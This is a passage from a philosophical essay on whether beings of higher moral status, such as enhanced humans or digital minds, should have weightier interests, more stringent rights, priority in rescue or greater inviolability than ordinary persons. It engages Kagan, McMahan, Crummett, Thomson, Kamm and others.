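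Adding a fixed amount for status gives strange results. Suppose S's status adds 90 to every loss. For a loss of 10, this gives the same total as multiplying by 10, but the totals differ for smaller and larger losses.

| Loss to S | Loss to P | S's total if we multiply by 10 | S's total if we add 90 |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100, so help S | 100, so help S |
| 1 | 50 | 10, so help P | 91, so help S |
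| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000, so help S | 1,090, so help P |

Suppose we give a higher-status being, S, more weight than a person, P, by adding 90 units to each of S's pains. S's itch then takes priority over P's migraine, but in a catastrophe S's status makes hardly any difference. The result also depends on how we count pains. A 10-unit headache for S counts as 100 units if it is one pain, but 910 if we treat it as ten pains of 1 unit each.

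McMahan thinks the reason that status adds must at least get stronger as the suffering gets worse, and he suspects that adding such a reason is the most plausible model. But if the added reason grows in proportion to the suffering, adding it gives the same result as multiplying the badness of the suffering. If a person's status adds a reason exactly as strong as the badness of her pain, −90 becomes −180, just as it does if we double it. In general, adding *k* times the badness is the same as multiplying it by 1 + *k*. S's weight of 10 could equally be described as an added reason nine times as strong as the badness of S's pain, and no choice between two patients would show which description was right.

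The verdicts differ only if the added reason grows at some other rate. For example, it might be nine times S's loss until the loss reaches 100 units, then stay at 900 for any larger loss. A loss of 1,000 to S would then count as 1,900, so a loss of 2,000 to P would outweigh it. Multiplying S's loss by 10 would instead favour S by five to one. Lloyd describes theories with the opposite pattern, in which status makes almost no difference to minor harms but a large difference to severe ones. Anyone who claims that S's interests weigh more should therefore specify whether the extra weight is the same for minor and severe harms.

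Gains and losses may need different weights too. People tend to think it is worse to make someone suffer than to deprive her of an equal amount of happiness. McMahan suggests this may be because reasons of status count more strongly against causing suffering than against preventing happiness. If so, S's pains might have a weight of 10 and its pleasures only 3.

### Weight or capacity?

If S has a weight of 10 and gains 5 units, the importance of its gain is 10 × 5 = 50. The importance is also 50 if S has a weight of 5 and gains 10 units, so we can't tell from the importance alone whether S has a high status or merely a lot to gain.

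*Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* calls this product *status-adjusted welfare* and recommends it as a common currency for unitarians and their opponents. Suppose two trustees of a charity agree that a grant to S would produce 50 units of status-adjusted welfare and a grant to P would produce 5. One trustee thinks S would gain ten times as much welfare as P. The other thinks they would gain the same amount, but that S's gain has ten times the weight. They can make the grant to S without settling this disagreement. If it then turns out that S and P would gain equally, the first trustee will have no preference between the grants, while the second will still favour S.

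We can't tell how much weight S's interests have by watching how S behaves. If S would put up with an hour of headache to hear a concert, the concert benefits S more than the headache harms it, and multiplying both amounts by 10 doesn't change which is larger. To find the weight, we need a measure of welfare that applies to both S and P and doesn't already include their status.

Whether a difference between two beings counts as a difference in welfare or in status depends partly on one's theory of welfare. Suppose S understands the universe far better than P does, and someone thinks this makes S's life matter more. According to objective list theories, things like knowledge and friendship are good for whoever has them, so S's understanding is part of its welfare, and a unitarian can agree that S has more to lose. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain affect welfare, so a hedonist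 who wants S's understanding to count in S's favour must give S's interests more weight because of it.

Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, also see a risk of double counting in Kagan's theory. A human's psychological capacities explain why she usually has more welfare at stake than an animal, and on Kagan's view they also increase the weight of each unit of welfare. If S's mind gave it ten times P's stakes and ten times P's weight, its claim would be a hundred times as strong as P's. When the stakes are equal, the capacities can seem irrelevant. Brouwer and van der Deijl imagine a villain who forces us to distribute a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, who will both forget it straight away, and ask why it should matter that the human can appreciate fine art.

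A defender of unequal weights could reply that status depends on agency rather than capacity for welfare. This would avoid counting the same capacity twice only if agency didn't also increase what a being has at stake. Kagan draws on both agency and capacity for welfare, and argues that it makes little substantive difference which we use.

### "Pain is pain"

Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, sums up the unitarian view as "pain is pain". Brouwer and van der Deijl quote a fuller statement, in which he says that how bad a pain is depends on its intensity and duration, regardless of whether a human or an animal feels it. DeGrazia asks how someone's intelligence or sensitivity could affect how much a given amount of pain matters. Singer and DeGrazia were writing about animals, but the question is just as hard to answer for S. If S and P have equally intense headaches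 for an hour, S's grasp of number theory does not seem to make its headache matter more.

Kagan argues in *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, a chapter of his book, that unitarians would beg the question if they appealed to equal consideration of interests, the principle he denies. His logic seems right. But DeGrazia is asking for an explanation, and a hierarchist without one must rely on intuitions about cases.

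Kagan thinks that if a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, it is more important to relieve the human's. Lloyd agrees, but only because a toothache disrupts more in a human's life than in a mouse's. He proposes a better test, in which a human and a dog each stub a toe. The human was doing nothing in particular, and neither expected the pain, which soon fades and is forgotten at once. Lloyd thinks the human's pain matters no more than the dog's, and that if the dog's were slightly worse, he would relieve the dog.

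Some people will still favour the human. Lloyd suspects this is because they find it easier to imagine being another human than being a dog. The same bias would work against S. If we find S's stubbed toe harder to imagine than our own, our feeling that it counts no more than ours may not be good evidence either.

McMahan tests the idea on a much worse pain. He once had kidney stones, and much of the time the pain was so extreme that it seemed to fill his mind and drive out thought. He supposes that a dog or a chimpanzee could have an almost identical experience. In his example, a stranger who can relieve only one of them tosses a coin to decide, and the animal wins. McMahan thinks the stranger ought to have helped him, and that he would have a complaint. He could say that persons have reason to be partial to one another, or that the pain was keeping him from more valuable activities. But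 he doubts that he could complain in good faith that the stranger should have favoured him because of his higher status.

We can put S in McMahan's place and a human in the animal's. A human stranger tosses a coin and S loses. S can't appeal to partiality, which would now favour the other patient, who is also human. S also can't complain that the pain harmed it more, since we have made the whole loss equal. Its only remaining complaint is that it is a higher sort of being, and it is hard to see why that should make its agony worse to leave untreated.

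McMahan, however, is inclined to disagree with Singer and think that an animal's suffering matters less than a person's, though he finds it hard to believe that it could matter much less. Most people think that a being's status affects how wrong it is to kill it, and he argues that reasons against killing are not fundamentally different from reasons against causing suffering. Death is bad mainly because of the good life it prevents, while suffering is bad in itself. It would be odd if a being's status gave us extra reason not to take away its future pleasures, but no extra reason not to make it suffer.

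Even if we accept this argument and apply it to S, it gives little support to a weight of 10. We can measure the weight a helper gives S's pain by lengthening P's pain until she no longer minds which of them she relieves. If an hour of kidney stones in S balances an hour and five minutes in P, S's weight is about 1.08, assuming that the badness of pain is proportional to its duration. With a weight of 10, the helper would have to relieve one hour of S's pain rather than nine hours of the same pain in P.

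It is easier to believe that equal suffering can matter unequally when we compare persons with beings of lower status. McMahan finds it hard to accept that an unconnected individual's pain matters as much as a person's, because only the person matters in herself. But P is a person and so also matters in herself, which means this reason does not support giving S's suffering more weight than hers.

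### The argument from distribution

Kagan's main argument against unitarianism is about fairness. If men were very well off and women very badly off, most of us would want to help the women, even if we could do slightly more good by helping the men. *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks* (Crummett 2021) sets out four principles that Kagan thinks could explain this. Egalitarians object to the gap itself, and prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Sufficientarians want to bring everyone up to a decent minimum. Desert theorists think people should be as well off as they deserve to be, and the women are no less deserving than the men.

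Kagan applies these principles to mice. Even a contented mouse has far less well-being than most humans, so if mice have the same status as us, each principle seems to require us to favour them heavily. We would have to shift resources from people to mice, birds and frogs, for instance by putting out expensive cheeses for the mice. Kagan finds this absurd. He thinks we should keep some kind of distributive principle, so he gives up unitarianism.

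Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that a prioritarian also cares how much each individual would gain. Suppose ten dollars will buy either a malaria net for a person or a fancy cheese for a mouse. Under the square-root rule from the previous section, raising the mouse's welfare from 4 to 5 units counts as an improvement of about 0.24, while raising the person's from 100 to 110 counts as about 0.49. The net therefore does about twice as much good, even though the person was already much better off. Cheese might also disturb the mouse's habitat, and we know little about what else would help. Brouwer and van der Deijl are surprised that Kagan objects to a demanding view, since his first book defended consequentialism against the charge that it demands too much.

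Crummett makes a similar reply, but finds a better argument in Kagan's text. Kagan also thinks it absurd to regard the gap between humans and mice as unfair, whether or not we have to do anything about it. Changing the size of the possible gains doesn't answer this argument.

Kagan's solution is to give animals weaker distributive claims than a person would have at the same level of well-being. Crummett explains that the sufficientarian's decent minimum would be much lower for a mouse than for a human. A mouse could then be below the human minimum without being below its own, and a miserable mouse would fall short by less than an equally miserable person. A desert theorist might say that people deserve more well-being simply because they are people. The priority view is harder to adjust, and *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes* describes some problems with Kagan's modified version.

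### Who counts as worse off?

One simple way to adjust the priority view would be to divide each being's welfare by its status before asking who is worse off. A mouse with 5 units and a status of 0.05 would then count as having 100, the same as a person with 100 units, and the apparent unfairness would disappear. But suppose S has 400 units and a status of 10, while P has 100 units and a status of 1. S would count as having 40 and P as having 100, so S would be considered worse off than P despite having four times as much welfare.

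Under the square-root rule, one more unit of welfare is worth about 1/(2√*level*) to a being at a given level. S's status could change the level we use for S, multiply the result, or do both.

| What S's status changes | Value of one more unit for S | Value of one more unit for P | Ratio of S to P |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| S's level | 0.079 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| S's weight | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |
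| S's level and weight | 0.79 | 0.05 | 16 |

With no adjustment for status, P has the stronger claim because she is worse off. If status changes both the level and the weight, S's claim is about sixteen times as strong as P's, even though S is better off and would gain no more than P.

There is something to be said for treating S as the worse off. Imagine a woman who spends her whole life in a warm cage with plenty of food and some company, and is a little better off than the happiest mouse. We would pity her and not the mouse. S, with its 400 units, might be in a similar position. But we can explain our pity by how much better the woman's life could have been. Take instead a serene god with a status of 10 who has 400 units of welfare and is incapable of having more. Nothing is missing from its life, but if we divide by status, it will always count as worse off than P. That is hard to accept.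 (Comparing each life with what the being is capable of has its own cost, since a super-beneficiary could count as deprived while living better than any human.)

Dividing by status also gives the wrong result for lives that are worse than nothing. If S's welfare is −400 and P's is −100, the division puts S at −40 and leaves P at −100. S suffers four times as much as P but counts as better off, so the adjustment weakens S's claim to help when S needs it most.

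Separate minimums avoid this problem. If the decent minimum is 100 for P and 1,000 for S, then at −400 S falls short by 1,400, and at −100 P falls short by 200. But when S is at 400 and P is at 100, S is 600 units short and P is not short at all. Sufficientarians see no pressing duty to improve the lives of those who have reached their minimum, so they would give S priority until it had ten times as much welfare as P. A person could agree that S's headaches matter more than hers and still object to giving S this priority.

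### Elves and Greenland sharks

Crummett argues that Kagan's reasoning about mice also undermines Kagan's own view. Fantasy stories often include elves, who have minds much like ours but live many times longer. On Kagan's theory, elves and humans have roughly the same status because they have similar psychological capacities. The elves are much better off, so egalitarian, priority and desert principles all seem to require society to favour humans heavily. Yet people who enjoy these stories don't think society should, and discrimination against elves in a story usually invites the same reaction as racism.

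An elven philosopher could borrow Kagan's argument and reason that if humans had the same status as elves, elves would have to give human interests massive priority, just as they would if their own lower class died at eighty. Since elves obviously don't have to do this, the philosopher would conclude that humans have a lower status. Crummett expects us to reject this conclusion, and Kagan has to reject it too, because his theory gives elves and humans equal status. He therefore can't use a difference in status to explain why the gap between elves and humans seems unobjectionable.

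Crummett's own explanation is that we tend to overlook natural inequalities. The gap in life expectancy between Black and white Americans troubles us because racism causes it, but the gap between people with good and bad genes troubles us much less. If elves lived longer only because society gave them all the resources, we would object to that too.

This leaves Kagan with a dilemma. If we are right to overlook natural inequalities, the gap between humans and mice is unobjectionable even if mice have our status, so his objection to unitarianism fails. If we are wrong to overlook them, our intuition about elves is mistaken, and Kagan has little reason to trust the similar intuition about mice that his argument depends on.

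For readers who distrust arguments about elves, Crummett compares Greenland sharks, which live for an estimated three to five hundred years, with mice, which live for a year or two. He supposes for the sake of argument that the two animals have equally sophisticated minds, and so the same status. If a zookeeper could improve either the sharks' tank or the mice's enclosure, and the sharks would benefit much more, few people would see the mice's short lives as a strong reason to choose them.

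A sufficientarian might say that humans and elves are both above the minimum for beings with their status, so neither has a complaint. Crummett replies that our idea of a decent life depends on how long members of our species normally live. If we were elves, we would regard a death at eighty much as we now regard the death of a child. Elves and humans with the same status must have the same minimum, so either the human or the elven judgment is wrong. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the correct minimum suited the human lifespan.

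Kagan could also reply that what matters is how well off beings are at each moment rather than over their whole lives. A human and an elf might be equally well off today, while a mouse is always worse off than both. But this would make it hard to explain why we mind when some people die at forty and others at ninety. It might not deal with the sharks either, because Crummett thinks that mice, as prey, are probably worse off than sharks from day to day too.

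If Crummett is right, Kagan loses his main argument against unitarianism, but he could still defend unequal weights in other ways, such as with the toothache case. Supra-persons might also reason about us as the elven philosopher does, finding it absurd that they should give up most of what they have for mere persons and concluding that we have a lower status. Ouyang thinks our own reaction to sharing with animals is probably a bias of the powerful. An emperor of ancient China would have thought it absurd to give away most of his wealth to ordinary people, but nobody now takes that as evidence that they mattered less than he did.

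## Stronger rights and additional rights

P keeps a rowing boat by a river. While she is away, a stranger needs to get his sick child to a doctor on the other side. Most people think he may take the boat, though he should return it, explain himself and pay for any damage. If he only wanted to avoid the walk to the bridge, he would have to leave the boat alone, even if the walk would bother him slightly more than a missing boat would bother P. The boat is hers, so it isn't enough for him to have a little more at stake than she does.

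The *stringency* of P's right over her boat is how much more someone else must have at stake than she does before he may take it. Suppose S keeps an identical boat next to P's. S might have the same right with greater stringency, so that someone may take P's boat to help one sick child but may take S's only to help a sick village. Or S might have a right that P lacks. Perhaps people need permission to tie up at S's jetty but not at P's. S could have either advantage without the other.

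### How much it takes to override a right

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave an influential account of stringency in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). In her terms, the stranger *infringes* P's claim to the boat whenever he takes it without P's permission, but *violates* it only if taking the boat was wrong. When he takes it for the sick child, he infringes the claim without violating it. P still has the claim, so the stranger owes her an explanation and perhaps a new oar.

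Thomson thinks people may infringe a claim if doing so would bring about enough good, suitably distributed, and that infringing a more stringent claim requires more good. Small gains to many people don't justify infringing a serious claim. Giving a hundred tourists ten enjoyable minutes each on the river doesn't justify taking a boat that P needs for her work. A claim's stringency depends on how much worse infringing it would make things for the person who has it. P's claim is more stringent if she runs a ferry than if she only rows on Sundays. Thomson applies the same test across people, so one person's claim is more stringent than another's if and only if infringing it would be worse for the first person than infringing the other claim would be for the second.

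Suppose that losing a boat for the day would lower S's and P's welfare by 10 units each. On Thomson's account, their claims are equally stringent even though S is a higher sort of being. Anyone who thinks S's right is stronger therefore has to add status to the account as a second source of stringency.

It can be added in two places. Suppose, for simplicity, that an ordinary person's right gives way when someone else would gain at least five times what the owner would lose. We could give S's losses a weight of 10, as in the previous section, and keep the factor of five. Or we could give S's losses the same weight as anyone's and raise the factor for S's rights to 50. If S owns the boat and P needs it, both changes have the same effect. In other cases their effects differ, as the table shows. It lists the gain that would justify taking the boat, as a multiple of the owner's loss.

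| Owner | Who needs the boat | If S's interests weigh ten times as much | If S's rights are ten times as stringent |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| P | Another mere person | 5 | 5 |
| S | P | 50 | 50 |
| P | S | 0.5 | 5 |
| S | Another supra-person | 5 | 50 |

The third row matters most to P. If S's interests weigh more, S may take P's boat even if S gains only half as much as P loses. P's right then protects her less against S than having no right would protect her against an equal. P would be much better off living next to a being who merely has more stringent rights, because her boat would be as safe as it was before S moved in, and the only change for her would be that she could hardly ever borrow S's.

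The fourth row is awkward for supra-persons. If their rights are fifty times as stringent against everyone, a supra-person with a sick child may not be permitted to take another supra-person's boat in an emergency where any human parent could take a human neighbour's. Making S's right more stringent only against mere persons would avoid this. But the strength of the right would then depend on whom it is held against as well as on what S is, and that looks more like the privilege of a caste.

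A promise can separate stringency from weight even more sharply. Suppose Dan has promised S and P, separately, never to read their diaries. He could read either without anyone finding out and without making S or P any worse off. Multiplying a loss of zero by ten still gives zero, so extra weight for S's interests does nothing to protect S's diary. A more stringent right could protect it. P's right might give way if reading her diary would spare someone a week of worry, and S's only if it would spare someone a year. This is the clearest example of a stronger right without a weightier interest, but it is also where Thomson's account gives the least support, since a breach that makes nobody worse off infringes a claim of very little stringency. (Some philosophers think a secret betrayal is bad for a person even if she never feels the effects, in which case the loss isn't zero.)

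S's greater ability to plan does not seem to explain why its rights would be more stringent than a person's if it has no more to lose. One could argue that rights protect a being's authority to run its own life, and that S has more of a life to run because it makes plans for the next five centuries. But if losing the boat upsets those plans, S does have more to lose. If it doesn't, S's ability to plan seems irrelevant. Nobody thinks that borrowing a neighbour's boat in an emergency is harder to justify if the neighbour is well organised.

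### A test for additional rights

Additional rights are easier to find than stronger rights, but many of them have nothing to do with moral status. A diabetic prisoner has a right to insulin that her cellmate lacks, even though the two have equal moral status.

Digital minds would have many rights of this kind. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) points out that someone could imprison, alter or copy such a mind inside a privately owned computer without anybody outside noticing, and that software piracy could amount to kidnapping. If S is a digital mind, it plausibly has a right to control whether it is copied. P has no such right today because nobody can copy her, so she lacks the interest that the right protects.

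Suppose there is a rule that nobody may read S's diary but anyone may read P's, although both would mind equally. S and P have the same interest, but the rule protects only S's. An additional right shows that S has higher status only if, like this one, it protects an interest in S that it leaves unprotected in P.

In his essay *Enhancing Moral Status?* (National Humanities Center, 2011), Ron Sandler proposes a different test, under which a being's status rises only when we owe it a new type of consideration. Suppose scientists engineer clever mice that find ordinary handling stressful. We should handle them differently, but only because we owe them the compassion we owe all mice. If scientists instead gave chimpanzees the practical reason of an adult human, the chimpanzees would gain rights, including the right to refuse further experiments. Both tests lead to the same conclusions here. Enhanced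 and ordinary chimpanzees share an interest in not being hurt, and the right to refuse gives that interest a protection that ordinary chimpanzees lack.

But a new type of consideration isn't necessarily a higher one. Sandler says that we might owe a tree respect but not compassion, because it can't feel. A mind that lost all its needs and vulnerabilities might gain some new form of respect but lose its claim to our compassion, and we couldn't use his test to decide whether its moral status had risen or fallen. Comparing how we treat the same interest in two beings avoids this problem. Sandler is also unsure which new capacities would give humans a novel status.

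Appealing to unique interests has its own problem, because whether an interest is unique depends on how broadly we describe it. S's interest in controlling its copies is unique under that description, but P shares it if we describe it as an interest in not having others use one's mind without permission. We could make every interest shared by describing it broadly enough, or make none shared by describing each as narrowly as "S's interest in S's diary".

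We can get round this by imagining that P acquires the interest, say because someone invents a scanner that can copy human minds. If P would then have the same right over her copies as S has over its own, the right comes with being copyable. If people would still need S's permission but could copy P as they liked, S has the higher status. We should change nothing else about P, because if we also gave her S's powers of reasoning, anyone who thinks those powers raise a being's status would expect her to gain the right for that reason.

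A being's special abilities can also be a reason to limit its rights. Bostrom and Shulman think we would need to adapt freedom of speech and freedom of reproduction for AI systems with superhuman abilities in those areas, much as campaign finance laws may restrict what billionaires can do with their money. They also suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even though these have the same moral status as similar minds created legally. S could therefore have higher moral status than P but fewer freedoms, so we can't rank their status by counting their rights.

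### Children and the vote

Voting seems to be a counterexample to the test. A ten-year-old has as great an interest as her mother in how their country is governed, and perhaps a greater one, since she will probably live with the results for longer, but only her mother can vote. The law therefore protects the mother's interest and apparently not the daughter's, yet few people conclude that mothers have higher moral status than their daughters.

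A vote differs from a claim to privacy because it is a power, and using it well takes some competence. Until the girl is old enough to vote, her parents, teachers and representatives have legal duties to look after her interests. So before concluding anything about status from a right that takes skill to use, we should also ask whether P's interest has some other protection that suits her, and whether she would get the right if she acquired the skill.

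In a comment on Sandler's essay, Wendell Wallach imagines a teenager who has developed self-control and reasoning early through enhancement and sues for the right to drive, drink and vote. He wonders whether this would give her more moral status than her peers, and suggests that we already judge teenagers this way by their maturity. Sandler replies that the case concerns how institutions should treat her, not necessarily her status. This seems right, because if she won, her classmates would lack her rights for the same reason they lack an adult's. They would gain those rights within a few years, and no one would think they had become more important.

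Buchanan applies a similar distinction to enhanced adults. He holds the threshold view, which Agar disputes, so he thinks all persons have the same moral status. But he thinks their rights can differ, because some rights require more competence than personhood does. If enhanced people made contracts, medicine and money so complicated that an unenhanced adult could no longer manage them, she might lose the right to make some of her own decisions. Similarly, a person with dementia may lose the right to control her bank account, but her pain still matters just as much. On this view, enhancement may threaten some of unenhanced people's rights without lowering their moral status.

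### A democracy that persons can't follow

*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas 2015) gives a political version of this loss. People usually think that adults may set up democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand and that children may not legally take part in. By analogy, "superenhanced beings" capable of far more sophisticated political cooperation than ours might have the right to replace our institutions with their own, even if we could no longer take part effectively. Douglas describes this as making ordinary humans more liable to permissible harm, meaning that we would be worse off without anyone having wronged us.

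A parliament of supra-persons might debate each bill for four seconds and publish its reasons as a ten-thousand-page proof, neither of which an ordinary person could follow. Whether excluding ordinary persons from this parliament involves higher status depends on the reason for excluding them. If the parliament appoints advocates for them, translates what it can and admits any person who learns to read the proofs, it excludes the rest for lack of competence, much as we exclude children. If it also turns away a person who has mastered the proofs, it excludes her for lacking something other than competence.

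The analogy with children is weaker than it looks, though. A small child couldn't vote sensibly in any workable democracy, whereas persons were running democracies before S arrived. P's abilities haven't changed, but S has made the task harder, so we also need to ask who may decide to do that.

Suppose a group of brilliant humans devise a tax system that only they can understand, and close parliament because its members would get in the way. The rest of us would have a complaint even if our taxes went down slightly. If supra-persons may do this to persons, for gains and losses of the same size, then they have a right that brilliant humans lack, and the difference seems to be one of status. But if they may do it only because their system would end famine, then the size of the benefit explains why they may do it. Douglas's example is compatible with both explanations.

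Some political philosophers would say that P has a complaint even then. They think shutting people out of political decisions insults them if they can act on reasons of justice, however well the decisions turn out. P can do this, unlike a small child. But many cognitively disabled adults can too, so anyone who would make this complaint against S has a reason to reconsider how complicated our own institutions are.

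### The pregnancy proposal

Most proposed examples of beings with higher moral status are imaginary, but Heloise Robinson's *Pregnancy and superior moral status* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024) proposes a real one, pregnant women. Robinson argues that anyone who accepts a threshold for personhood has strong reasons to recognise a second threshold, which a woman crosses by becoming pregnant. In Robinson's view, the woman has superior moral status while she is pregnant, and this status belongs to her and doesn't depend on the status of the fetus.

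Robinson (2023), in *A new argument on personhood, based on pregnancy*, compares pregnancy with the abilities usually discussed for enhanced humans. She isn't sure what use it would be to memorise hundreds of thousands of digits of pi, but she considers the power to create a human being both real and useful. She also insists that pregnancy is a way of being as well as a kind of work, and expects her argument to have practical and legal consequences.

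She argues for the second threshold on the grounds that a pregnant woman is in some sense more than one individual, plays an essential part in continuing the human race, and bears serious burdens. These are all good reasons to treat pregnant women well, but each could justify better treatment without higher status, because the first is about numbers, the second about usefulness, and the third about need or what others owe them in return.

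A heavily pregnant woman and an old man with a bad hip both have a stronger claim to the last seat on a crowded bus than a healthy young man, because standing would hurt them. To look for higher status, we need a case without that extra need. A woman who is three weeks pregnant, feels well and doesn't yet know she is pregnant may already have crossed Robinson's threshold. It is hard to believe that she has a better claim to the seat than an equally tired woman who isn't pregnant. Robinson might answer that higher status need not affect every small decision, but then she would have to find another case where status makes a difference and need, numbers and usefulness do not.

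Some critics in the same journal argued that women who can't have children are already disadvantaged, and that treating them worse than women who are pregnant by choice would add to this. Another objection was that we shouldn't invoke moral status to explain an obligation if a less drastic explanation is enough, which is a sensible rule for S's rights too.

Robinson expects disagreement and thinks that people who have never been pregnant may be unable to appreciate fully what she is trying to convey. Someone could make the same excuse for S's superiority. But many women have been on both sides of Robinson's proposed threshold and can report whether they thought others owed them more while they were pregnant, apart from anything owed because of physical discomfort or for the baby's sake. No one can make a similar report about supra-persons, because no one has yet been one.

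### Who should be rescued first

A claim to rescue is harder to classify than a claim to a boat. Suppose a lifeguard has a duty to help every swimmer on her beach. S, a being with higher moral status, and P, a person, are both drowning. She can reach only one, so she will fail in her duty to the other. S might have priority because its life matters more, because its right to her help is stronger, or because it has a separate right to go first.

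These could lead to quite different practices. A right to go first might only break ties, so the lifeguard would ignore it if P were slightly closer or slightly more likely to survive. A weight of 10 would have her swim past P to reach S even if her chance of saving S were only a fifth of her chance of saving P. At the extreme, S would come first whatever was at stake, and she would treat S's sprained wrist while P drowned. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* supports only the first of these practices, because Clarke and Savulescu say that the rescuer must save the being of higher status "all else being equal". A claim to be rescued first is also a claim only on the lifeguard, so it would not give S a right to the only life jacket if P were wearing it.

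Priority can still leave P much worse off than before S existed. One commenter on Sandler's essay imagines that scientists raise most chickens to the mental level, and hence the status, of chimpanzees. The remaining chickens keep their status, but they are now fed last if scarce food goes first to animals of higher status.

Sandler accepts this and compares it to population growth, which also reduces everyone's fair share without wronging anyone. The comparison somewhat understates what P could lose. Adding more equals shrinks everyone's share together, whereas a rule of priority could leave the supra-persons' shares unchanged while P's shrank to nothing.

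### When the rescuer isn't sure

A rescuer may not know whether S, the post-human, has higher status than P, the human. Clarke and Savulescu advise saving the post-human anyway as the safe choice, since saving the human might be wrong and saving the post-human supposedly can't be.

The argument assumes that the post-human's status is at least as high as the human's. That may be reasonable for an enhanced human. But a rescuer who comes across an artificial mind might suspect both that it has superhuman status and that it feels nothing and has no status, in which case either choice could be wrong.

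The argument applies too widely because it works with any probability of higher status above zero. Suppose a rescuer thinks there is one chance in a million that people with very high IQs have higher moral status than the rest of us. By the same reasoning, she would always have to save the cleverer of two drowning humans. Clarke and Savulescu are convinced that all ordinary adults are equals, but a rescuer would need to have no doubt at all about this to avoid the result, and few people are that certain of anything in ethics.

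The mistake, if it is one, is to assume that a rescuer may save whichever of two equals she likes. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that when we can't save everyone, we could show equal concern by tossing a coin. John Broome later argued that fairness requires us to satisfy equal claims equally, and that when two people have equal claims to something we can't divide, we can at least give them equal chances of getting it. If that is correct, a rescuer who always chooses the post-human is wronging the human whenever the two are equals, because she gives him no chance.

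The safe bet has then gone, and the rescuer has to weigh one possible wrong against another. Let *p* be the probability that the post-human has higher status, *A* how wrong it would be to let it die in that case, and *B* how wrong it would be to deny an equal his chance. If she simply saves the post-human, the expected wrong is (1 − *p*)*B*. If she tosses a coin, the post-human loses half the time, so the expected wrong is *pA*/2. She should therefore save the post-human without tossing a coin only if

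*pA*/2 > (1 − *p*)*B*

If *A* is ten times *B*, this is true when *p* is greater than one in six. If *p* is one in a hundred, *A* must be more than 198 times *B*. Clarke and Savulescu's advice may still be correct for a being that very probably has higher status, but the rescuer now has to judge how probable that is, which their argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

One could reply that *B* is tiny, since rescuers at sea don't toss coins and nobody blames a man for swimming towards whichever person he saw first. But he might just as easily have seen the other person first. If a lifeboat service tells its crews always to pick up post-humans first, every human who sails near a post-human knows in advance that the post-human would be rescued before him, and he may reasonably mind that more than one rescuer's hasty choice.

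Partiality threatens the other half of the argument, the claim that saving the human might be wrong. In a note, Clarke and Savulescu allow that if some forms of partiality are justified, people may be permitted to favour members of their own group even over beings of higher status. If a human rescuer may save the human whatever the post-human's status, she does not risk acting wrongly by doing so, and may save either one.

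A mother might even have a duty to save her son instead of a being with higher moral status, but such duties have limits. Suppose she may save him instead of two strangers but not instead of a thousand. She could then presumably save him instead of a being whose life counts for as much as two persons' lives, but not instead of one whose life counts for as much as a thousand. She would therefore have to know roughly how much higher the being's status was, not just that it was higher.

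Lifeguards on duty, hospitals and coastguards must be impartial, so they can't use partiality to justify saving the human. Clarke and Savulescu's argument should apply best to rescuers like these. But these are also the rescuers we most expect to give equals an equal chance of rescue.

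## Protection from being sacrificed for others

A lifeguard who saves S and leaves P to drown hasn't used P, since she could have saved S just as well if P had stayed at home. Killing P to save S is morally different. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people who can't get off the track, and a bystander on a footbridge can stop it only by pushing the large man next to him into its path. Most people think he must not push the man. Most also think that if he could switch the trolley onto a side track, he may do so even though it would kill one person there. One person dies and five live in both cases, but the difference seems to be that pushing the man uses his body to stop the trolley.

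A being has *inviolability* to the extent that it is wrong to harm it as a means of helping others, even when doing so would produce more good. Ordinary persons have much of this protection, and someone who says that a being has higher moral status than a person may mean that it has more.

### What others may do to us

The American philosopher Frances Kamm developed the idea of inviolability to solve a puzzle about rights. Suppose a murderer sent the trolley towards the five. Pushing the large man would violate his right not to be killed, but it would prevent five violations of the same right, so anyone who cares about that right seems to have a reason to push. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

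Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams looked for an answer in the agent's position. The bystander becomes a killer if he pushes, whereas otherwise the killer is someone else. In *Frances Kamm*, Voorhoeve (2009) records Kamm explaining why this didn't satisfy her. She imagined that she had set a bomb that would kill five people and could now stop it only by killing a sixth. All the deaths would be her doing, so if her own record were what mattered, she ought to kill the sixth person, but she thought this would still be wrong.

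So she turned to the victims. If the bystander may kill one person to stop five murders, then any of us may be killed for that purpose, including the five. If he may not, we all have a higher status, and the five keep theirs even while the murderer is killing them. A review of Kamm's 2007 book *Intricate Ethics* illustrates this with three people. If we may violate Joe's rights to prevent similar violations of Jim's and Susan's, all three have a lower status, although Jim and Susan come to no harm. In a 1992 article quoted by the philosopher Henry Richardson, Kamm wrote that the permission, "not any actual violation of persons", makes people less inviolable.

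We therefore can't measure a being's inviolability by counting how often others harm it. A pig in a sanctuary is no more inviolable than one in a slaughterhouse, and a king doesn't become less inviolable by being murdered. Nagel later cautiously came to a similar view. He thought that torture is terrible for the victim, and that it would be even worse for her if torturing her were not wrong.

Kamm still thinks the number of lives matters. If we could protect either one person or five from the same violation without mistreating anyone, she thinks we should protect the five.

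Inviolability also doesn't depend on how much the victim would lose. The man on the bridge and the man on the side-track would both lose their lives, but only the man on the bridge has a right that forbids the bystander to act. Woollard (2008), in *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability*, explains that for Kamm the main function of rights is to reflect a being's worth, so two people with the same interests at stake may have different protection when they are treated in different ways. McMahan describes a woman who understands that her remaining life will contain much more bad than good but still wants to live. Killing her painlessly might benefit her, but it would wrong her. If he is right, S could have more protection than P without having more to lose.

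### Saving and sacrificing

In 1991 Shelly Kagan pointed out that a being can also matter in another way, if others are permitted to do more to save it. Kamm calls this *saveability*. If the bystander must not push, each of us is better protected from being used to save others, but he may also do less to save any of us who ends up on a track. Raising the number of lives that would justify killing one person makes everyone more inviolable and less saveable. Kagan saw no reason to think this makes us more important overall.

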